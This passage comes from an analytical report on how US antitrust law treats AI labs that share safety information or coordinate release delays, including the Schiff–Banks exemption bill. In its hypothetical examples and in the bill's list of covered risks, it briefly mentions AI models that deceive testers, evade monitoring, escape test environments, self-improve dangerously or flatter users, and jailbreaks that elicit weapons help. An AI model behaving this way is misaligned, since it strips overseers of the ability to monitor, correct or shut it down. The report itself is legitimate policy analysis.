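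ICLE also proposed a safe harbour for data sharing, with no limit on market share. It would apply if an independent third party runs the exchange, the data are aggregated or anonymised, the firms leave out current prices and business plans, and other companies can join on equal terms. The proposal was mainly meant for AI training data. A pool of incident reports might qualify, though equal access would be a problem if the reports explained how to defeat a model's safeguards.

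The submissions add less evidence than their number suggests. ICLE and the Competitive Enterprise Institute both cite past statements by Anthropic and Felstead's article on safety collaborations. ICLE argues that the harm comes mostly from projects that companies never start, which is plausible, but such harm is hard to measure. None of these submissions identifies a safety project that a lab abandoned on antitrust advice.

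### ITIF's three-factor test

ITIF turned the considerations in the FTC's 2014 post into a simple three-factor test: whether the information is strategic or routine, whether it is historical or current, and whether it is aggregated and anonymous or specific to one company. ITIF did not discuss AI safety, and its section on AI is about pricing algorithms.

ITIF would presume an exchange lawful if the information is old enough, suitably aggregated and not strategic. Last year's total number of incidents at six labs would probably qualify, but an engineer would learn little from it. A jailbreak that a lab discovered yesterday is technical and unrelated to prices, but it is current and concerns one company's model. It would fail two of the three conditions, even though it is far more useful than the incident total to a rival's safety team and hardly more useful to its sales team.

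For safety findings, the first factor should therefore matter most. The agencies took roughly this approach to cyber threats in 2014, when they relied on the technical nature of the information and did not require companies to wait three months or combine their reports. ITIF wants to build on the old safety zone with a tiered system, so it might accept a separate tier for technical warnings.

### Who opposed safe harbours

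In a joint comment, eleven state attorneys general and their counterpart in Washington, DC, opposed categorical and industry-specific exceptions. They accepted that cooperation between competitors can be beneficial but wanted courts to examine each arrangement under the rule of reason. In their view, an exchange should not get automatic protection just because it uses old or aggregated data, passes through an intermediary or includes many sellers. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, summarises the comment.

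The attorneys general also wanted a stricter standard for ancillary restraints, under which a restraint would not qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project. For example, labs that agreed to release nothing until they had finished testing one another's models would have to show that the testing reasonably required the delay.

The venture capital firm a16z (2026) took a position between the two camps. It asked for safe harbours that expressly cover AI evaluation and the sharing of information about misuse, but not for companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. It also wanted exchanges about future innovation plans to remain "highly suspect". The proposal would suit the start-ups a16z invests in, and it responds to a real danger that the largest labs could use safety work to exclude smaller ones. But those labs train the models whose failures matter most, so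 a rule that left them out would fail to cover much of the information worth sharing.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) asked the agencies to consider privacy in any new guidance. Privacy matters here because the signs of distillation that labs might exchange include customers' account details and prompts. Labs would need to remove or disguise information about honest users, just as companies must remove unrelated personal information under the 2015 cybersecurity law.

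### The routes already open

Labs that don't want to wait for new guidelines have several options:

| Route | What the labs get | Time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current view of a specific plan | Often months | Does not bind the FTC, states or private plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | The view of the FTC or its staff | Often months | Does not bind the Justice Department, states or private plaintiffs |
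| Notice of a research venture | Single instead of treble damages | No approval needed; file within 90 days of a written agreement | Labs can still lose a lawsuit |
| Standards body | A way to agree on tests and methods openly | Depends on the body | Members remain liable for what they agree |

According to ICLE, the Justice Department concluded in a 2020 business review letter that Avanci's platform for licensing 5G patents was "unlikely to harm competition", partly because patent owners could still license separately. Such a letter states only the department's intentions as of its date. But the department says in its rules that it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure, which should reassure executives who fear prison.

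FTC advisory opinions work similarly. If the commissioners approve a plan and later change their minds, they will not proceed against a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and stops promptly when told to. FTC staff opinions, which are more common, leave the commissioners freer to act.

Just Security objects that both procedures "often take months", which is too slow when researchers find a danger that other labs need to know about at once. This is a good objection to seeking approval for each warning, but a weaker one to seeking approval once for a standing arrangement, such as a channel for labs to report any working jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's members took twenty months to reach their information-sharing agreement, so a review lasting a few months would not have delayed it much. New kinds of danger would still fall outside the approved plan, and labs would then have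 to seek approval again or risk sharing without it.

The agencies can also answer requests much faster. In March 2020 they said they would aim to answer those about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could set the same target for requests about AI safety without changing any law.

The research-venture law dates from 1984. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993, when it became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The ventures it covers include those that collect and exchange research information, which could cover a good deal of safety work. Courts judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason whether or not it notifies the agencies. To limit damages to the actual loss, the venture must tell the agencies who its members are and what it aims to do, and the agencies then publish a notice. It doesn't have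 to reveal its methods. The act applies to both state and federal antitrust claims, so it limits what private plaintiffs and states can win, which guidance cannot do.

According to Just Security, AI labs generally cannot use the act because formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving research. This is convincing for a quick call between engineers at different labs, but less so for a standing project, such as a joint study of how to detect distillation, which would need a contract anyway to protect trade secrets. The act's main weakness is that it does not make a venture lawful. If a plaintiff proves that the venture unreasonably harmed competition, the labs still have to pay for the harm and stop.

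Standards bodies let labs cooperate more openly. In 2004 Congress extended the research law's protections to standards bodies that follow fair procedures, including openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, but not to the companies taking part. A body controlled by three large labs might struggle to qualify, since smaller developers and customers would have little influence.

Safety standards can also be used against competitors. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the electrical code of the National Fire Protection Association. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that holds wires, had packed a meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but it was also a cheaper rival to their product. The Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected political petitioning. AI labs could avoid similar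 suspicion by letting outsiders vote on a safety test and publishing the evidence for it.

Supporters of the existing routes think they are enough. Miller argues that the routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight, so labs can choose one to fit the project. An article in ProMarket, an antitrust publication, suggests that asking a regulator for guidance would also help keep cooperation good for competition. Labs under review have to explain why they need each restriction, which they might not do if they already had an exemption. The existing routes seem adequate for joint research and planned tests, but much less so for urgent warnings of a kind nobody anticipated.

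### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

On 17 November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, which surveyed a panel of antitrust experts on how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The experts could answer that existing law was enough, or that companies needed an exemption or guidance.

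Most of these respondents rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business reviews and advisory opinions, and warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That respondent also objected to weighing safety against harm to competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. Two saw no need for either an exemption or guidance, though one of them wanted the government to regulate AI development directly. Only one respondent was open to an exemption.

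These opinions deserve some weight because the Chamber's panel includes former senior officials of both agencies from seven administrations. But they don't measure what antitrust lawyers in general think, because the Chamber chose the panel and printed only seven answers. It also gave no names, so readers cannot tell whether a respondent advises an AI company or one of its rivals.

The wording of the question matters more, because the Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating releases, the hardest kind of cooperation to defend. An expert who opposes an exemption for that might support one for warnings about jailbreaks. The second option also combined an exemption with guidance, although most respondents wanted to separate them. The panel is therefore useful evidence that specialists would resist a broad exemption, but it provides little evidence about how they would view a narrow one for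 sharing information.

### Why guidance does not bind plaintiffs or states

Congress wrote the Sherman Act and courts interpret it, so the agencies can promise not to bring certain cases but cannot make illegal conduct lawful or take away anyone else's right to sue. Felstead suggests in Lawfare that new guidance could signal that the agencies will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but could still apply the per se rule to an agreement covering that research.

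States sometimes disagree with the federal government on antitrust enforcement. In 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict in April, as Semafor reported. States can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, and most also have their own antitrust laws. California's attorney general, whose state is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, was among those who opposed categorical safe harbours in the inquiry.

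Private plaintiffs have even less reason to follow the agencies' priorities. The subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown pact want treble damages, and a federal decision not to investigate would not end their case. Guidance could still make a lab's lawyers more willing to approve an exchange, since it would lower the risk of a federal investigation and of the private lawsuits that often follow. But a later administration could withdraw the guidance, as the previous administration did with the 2000 guidelines a few weeks before leaving office.

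## The proposed US antitrust exemption for AI security risks

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate, H.R. 9914 in the House) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they cooperate against certain dangers from AI. It follows the cybersecurity sharing law of 2015 but goes further by letting competitors agree to delay a model. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives George Whitesides (Democrat) and Bob Latta (Republican) introduced the bill in July 2026. As of early December 2026, it has not become law.

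### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for any of these to happen:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a company that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises, trains or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
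3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

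This list would settle many of the doubts about the 2015 law. It includes a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a model that lies to its testers, and distillation by a Chinese lab if it seriously threatens national security. Distillation by a French start-up would count only if it created one of the other dangers, for instance if the start-up put a model skilled at hacking on the open internet without safeguards. The bill would not cover distillation that only reduces a lab's sales.

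The list leaves out much of what safety teams work on, including biased decisions, invented facts and chatbots that encourage users' delusions.

### What companies could do, and what they would have to prove

Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, including software, hardware, data and staff. For example, one lab could lend another computing power for a safety test. This part of the bill does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 law also excludes exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition, but the AI bill does not mention them. This omission would make it easier for labs to compare suspicious accounts or discuss a flaw in a model before its release.

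Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, so the restriction could start the same day. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

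Both kinds of cooperation must have the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, but other purposes are allowed if they account for only an insubstantial part of the action. Suppose a lab sends a rival ten pages on how its model escaped from a test environment. A court would probably overlook a sentence saying that the fix also made the model faster, but might not overlook a page about when the model will go on sale.

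The exemption is an affirmative defence. A company that relies on it must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 law imposes no such burden. A company's purpose is a question of fact, so a judge might be unable to rule until the plaintiffs had read the labs' messages and questioned their staff. The bill would therefore make lawsuits easier for the labs to win but not necessarily short, and a cautious lawyer would still want a written reason for each exchange.

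A company that receives information must use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The bill does not define "reasonable". An obvious start would be to name the recipients and log who opens each document.

The bill gives the Justice Department two ways to get an injunction despite the exemption. The department can ask a court to stop conduct that breaks antitrust law if the companies cannot prove their purpose and good faith. Even if they can, the department may succeed by showing that their cooperation is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, it might argue that a joint delay by American labs would let a Chinese lab take the lead. An administration that wanted faster AI development would find this argument useful, though it would have to persuade a judge.

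### Four exchanges between Lab A and Lab B

| What the labs do | Covered risk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A gives Lab B a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons | Weapons | Exempt |
| Lab A explains how it made its model flatter users less | Usually none | Ordinary antitrust law applies |
| Lab A shows Lab B evidence that its model evades oversight | Loss of control | Exempt |
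| Both labs postpone their next models by six weeks | Depends on the reason | Exempt if they give notice first and can prove their purpose |

The filter is the easiest case, but Lab A still has to be careful about disclosing costs. Lab B's engineers will want to know how much computing the filter needs for each request. Lab A could tell them the filter's size and how many milliseconds it takes, but a dollar figure would fall outside the exemption.

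Flattery can do harm, for instance by encouraging a user's delusions. A lawyer might argue that it falls under loss of control, because a model's flattery may lead its developers to trust a faulty safety test. That argument could work for a model that helps with research, but hardly for a chatbot that gives feedback on poems. Less flattery may also be a selling point, which makes it harder to prove an exclusive purpose. Lab A could probably share the method lawfully anyway, because it is technical and reveals no prices or plans. The danger is that lawyers would come to treat the six risks as a complete list of what labs may discuss.

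The proposed exemption improves most on the 2015 law in how it treats evidence about oversight. Lab A could explain how its model avoided the monitoring system, which part of its training probably caused this, and what fixed it, all before releasing the model, when the warning is most useful. It should still leave out the release date unless Lab B needs it to deal with the danger.

Whether the exemption protects a joint delay depends on facts that outsiders may never see. If both labs' models have helped testers design a pathogen, and the labs need six weeks to fix them, they have a good case for protection. But suppose Lab B was already running five weeks late because it lacked chips, and proposed the delay mainly to stop Lab A from getting ahead. If the plaintiffs found an email saying so, Lab B could not prove the purpose that the exemption requires. The bill is unclear on whether Lab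 A would lose its protection too.

The slowdown pact alleged in the *Buist* lawsuit would not qualify, because the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies gave the government any such notice. A future pact might qualify, because the labs could name self-improving AI as the risk and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

### Trade secrets, contracts and foreign law

The bill would exempt companies only from antitrust law. It uses the 2015 law's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust law where it is consistent with federal law. The exemption would therefore also cover claims by states and private plaintiffs.

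The bill would leave trade-secret and contract claims in place. If Lab A had bought the filter's training examples from a contractor and promised to keep them confidential, the contractor could still sue Lab A for passing them on. An engineer who sent Lab B the evidence about oversight without permission would have no defence under the bill, and Lab A could still dismiss her. Customers whose account details the labs exchanged could also object. The 2015 law protects companies from some of these lawsuits, but the AI bill does not.

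Labs would therefore still need their suppliers' consent and a non-disclosure agreement, though the internal controls the bill requires would also help protect trade secrets.

The bill cannot change EU law either. A joint delay by labs that sell in Europe could be exempt under US law and still be a restriction of competition by object under Article 101.

### The attempts to use the defence bill

The idea of an exemption is older than the dispute over pacing. Felstead quotes a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute that would have protected exchanges of information and assistance about "frontier model risk". The quoted exemption did not mention agreements to delay.

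In June 2026 Latta proposed adding a broader version to the House's defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required labs to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC before a delay. Either agency could have removed the exemption by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition, and it would not have had to convince a court first, so few lawyers would have relied on the exemption.

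Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July shows that it was left to "lie on the table", meaning that senators could take it up later. Ten days afterwards the sponsors introduced the separate bill, which differs in three important ways:

- It protects agreements to delay. The amendments had protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay.
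- It names distillation by the four countries as a covered risk, and moves threats from those countries from fifth place to first.
- It gives the FTC no special role, and the Justice Department must prove its case in court.

The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, says little about delays. It concentrates on China and reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It lists only sharing threat information and assistance as things companies could do, and includes boycotts among the things that stay illegal. But the bill's ban on boycotts limits only exchanges of information and assistance, so labs that gave notice and jointly cut off a Chinese-controlled customer could argue that they had agreed to limit the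 "use" of AI. Congress should settle this point, since the sponsors mainly promise a joint response to distillation.

The defence bill has not yet created the exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow version in that bill earlier in the year, but by September she wrote that they had sought it. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote the same week that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

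Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the exemption could return there. Otherwise the separate bill will die when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, expects more congressional scrutiny of AI companies. A bipartisan bill could survive the change, but the new members may be less willing to favour the largest companies.

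### Suspicion of the large labs

The critics mostly doubt the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, but he does not oppose all cooperation. Felstead notes that he dissented when the FTC withdrew its old guidelines on cooperation. The two requests are also compatible, since a lab might sincerely want a law that binds everyone and permission to cooperate until Congress passes one.

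The administration's charge of "moat-digging" was about a broader request than the Schiff–Banks bill. According to Law360, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The bill requires a covered risk, but it would still allow some slowdowns, so the charge remains relevant to it.

A delay alone would do little to protect large labs from competition, because it gives smaller companies time to catch up. Sharing safety information only among themselves would protect them more. If the three largest labs exchanged their best defences only with one another, they could tell customers that everyone else's models were less safe. The bill would protect small developers that cooperate, but it would not require large labs to include them. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring labs to offer safety findings to any developer that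 can keep them confidential.

Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime, so they object more to the exemption than to the talks. Google's support for the bill will not reassure them. Google is the only leading lab that Schiff's office names as a supporter, although the list ends with "and others".

### Schnabel and Crane's reply

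The fullest defence of the bill is the Just Security article by Schnabel and Crane, who developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute. They argue that the burden of proof, internal controls, advance notice and injunctions make abuse "highly unlikely". Their argument is convincing for warnings about a particular flaw, which leave a technical record a court can examine, but less so for delays, because the companies know far more than the Justice Department about whether a model is dangerous.

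Most of the US Chamber of Commerce's panel preferred guidance to an exemption. Schnabel and Crane would welcome guidance, but they think it would not be enough because it does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

The best examples for the exemption are steps that no lab would want to take alone. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of a new frontier model, and earlier reports had suggested 90 days. A lab that offered the government 90 days might lose customers to one that offered 30. If several labs agreed on 90, none would fall behind the others, but they would be agreeing on when to release their products.

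The other example concerns distillation. Anthropic first released a preview of its Mythos model only to trusted partners, partly because a wider release would have exposed it to copying. Limiting access prevents copying only while no similar model is on general sale. If Labs A, B and C have equally capable models and Lab C sells to everyone, a copier can use Lab C's model instead. To prevent this, all three labs would have to limit their early customers, and a court might call that an output restriction.

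Schnabel and Crane also cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in cyber abilities in 2025 but only 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. This narrowing is a good reason for urgency, but it does not show how much of the gap a joint release policy would restore.

They admit that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also hold back cooperation. Their evidence that antitrust is a central obstacle comes partly from off-the-record meetings, where employees of leading developers often mention their lawyers' concerns. These accounts are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them, and the employees may not know their company's other reasons for not cooperating.

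### Felstead's reforms

Felstead supports a narrow exemption for sharing information and thinks the Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft has "considerable merit". For pauses, he suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the 1993 law on joint research, to let labs restrict output if the restriction is demonstrably linked to reducing a risk and follows a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Only specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability, would justify a restriction.

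These conditions are stricter than those in the Schiff–Banks bill, which has no time limit and keeps the notices secret. The protection would also be weaker, because the research law provides only for review under the rule of reason and, for labs that notify the agencies, actual rather than triple damages. A judge might still refuse to count safety as a benefit, as the Supreme Court did in the 1978 engineers' case. Felstead's amendment would therefore work much better if Congress also told courts to take safety into account.

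Felstead's other suggestions would not need Congress. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and the Justice Department could invite labs to submit plans for review. An invitation might matter because the department may decline to state its intentions if a lab applies without one, which would leave the lab more exposed than before.

He also suggests further study of section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. This could suit a joint response to Chinese distillation, but it would depend heavily on the president's goodwill.

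### A legal duty instead of an agreement

If a law required every frontier developer to stop work on a model that failed a specified test, labs would not need any agreement among themselves. The law would also bind labs that would have stayed out of a voluntary pact. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

A legal duty could replace some of the agreements that Schnabel and Crane want to protect. For example, Congress could require labs to give the government 90 days of access to each model before release, and no lab would have to ask what its rivals were offering. But legislators would have to decide in advance which tests count and which results are dangerous. Labs that discover an unexpected problem can agree on a response within days, while Congress may take years to change a threshold. Even with a duty to pause, Lab B would not learn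 why Lab A's model failed, so the case for protecting information exchanges would remain.

### Permission from a state

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can act without waiting for Congress to let AI companies coordinate on safety measures without breaking federal antitrust law.

The underlying rule, known as the state-action doctrine, comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that limited raisin sales to support prices. Private growers could not lawfully have agreed on such a limit themselves, but the Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states. Companies that cooperate under a state programme share this protection if the programme meets two conditions set out in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980).

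The state must first have clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition. A law that only encouraged labs to work together on safety would probably not meet this requirement. In 2013 the Court held that Georgia had not authorised its hospital authorities to eliminate competition by giving them a general power to buy hospitals. A state would have to specify, for instance, that labs may jointly delay models that fail a test for dangerous abilities.

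The state must also actively supervise what the companies do. Officials must review the actual terms and have the power to reject or change them. In the *Midcal* case, California enforced wine prices that producers had set but never checked whether they were reasonable, so the scheme had no protection. In 2015 the Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Practising dentists held most of the board's seats, and nobody independent had supervised it. A state therefore could not hand the job to a standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without independent supervision.

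Supervision makes this route safer for the public than the Schiff–Banks bill, which only requires labs to give notice, but also slower and more expensive. California would need officials who could judge whether a particular model justified a six-week delay, and who would be hard for the labs to fool. They could reasonably review a standing plan for pauses, but not every urgent warning between engineers.

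State permission would also protect labs only from federal antitrust law. Another state could still sue them under its own antitrust law, and Congress could override the programme. Federal farm policy supported California's raisin programme, whereas a state that authorised an AI slowdown now would be acting against an administration that has called the labs' request for an exemption moat-digging.
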